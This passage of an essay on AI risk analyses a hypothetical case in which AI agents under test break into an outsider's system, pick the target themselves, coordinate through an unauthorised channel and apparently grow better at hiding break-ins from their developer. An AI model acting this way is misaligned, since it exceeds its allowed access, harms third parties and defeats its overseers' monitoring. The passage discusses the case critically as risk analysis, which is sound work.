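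But one corrected failure doesn't show that harm per use is falling. To know that, we would also need to count the tests in which nothing went wrong and the break-ins that nobody noticed. Suppose the developer finds 2 break-ins in 1,000 tests one year and 6 in 10,000 the next. The rate seems to have fallen from 0.2 to 0.06 per cent. But suppose the agents had become better at hiding break-ins, so that the developer caught all of them in the first year but only one in five in the second. Then there were 30 in the second year, and the rate rose to 0.3 per cent.

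The optimistic reading also assumes that developers will pause. The developer in the example did, but a company that fears its competitors might not. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy expect whoever sacrifices safety to move ahead in a race to build advanced AI. One of the sceptics they quote doubts that anyone would race without any thought for safety. That may be true, but a company can give safety some thought and still restart its tests too soon.

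On the other reading, the harm comes from a mechanism that earlier technologies lacked, in which the agents choose the target themselves and work together through a channel that nobody authorised. Such a case would also challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, since these agents harm an outsider during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better controls would have prevented the break-in. The strength of that reply depends on how often careful developers leave such gaps.

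This second reading also leaves things unexplained. If the agents are already beyond ordinary control, it is unclear why their developer can stop them, or why they pursue something as modest as a test score. A badly configured test is an ordinary human error, much like the closed valves at Three Mile Island. Software has also escaped from experiments before. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But Morris had written every step his program could take, while the agents in the example work out for themselves how to get in.
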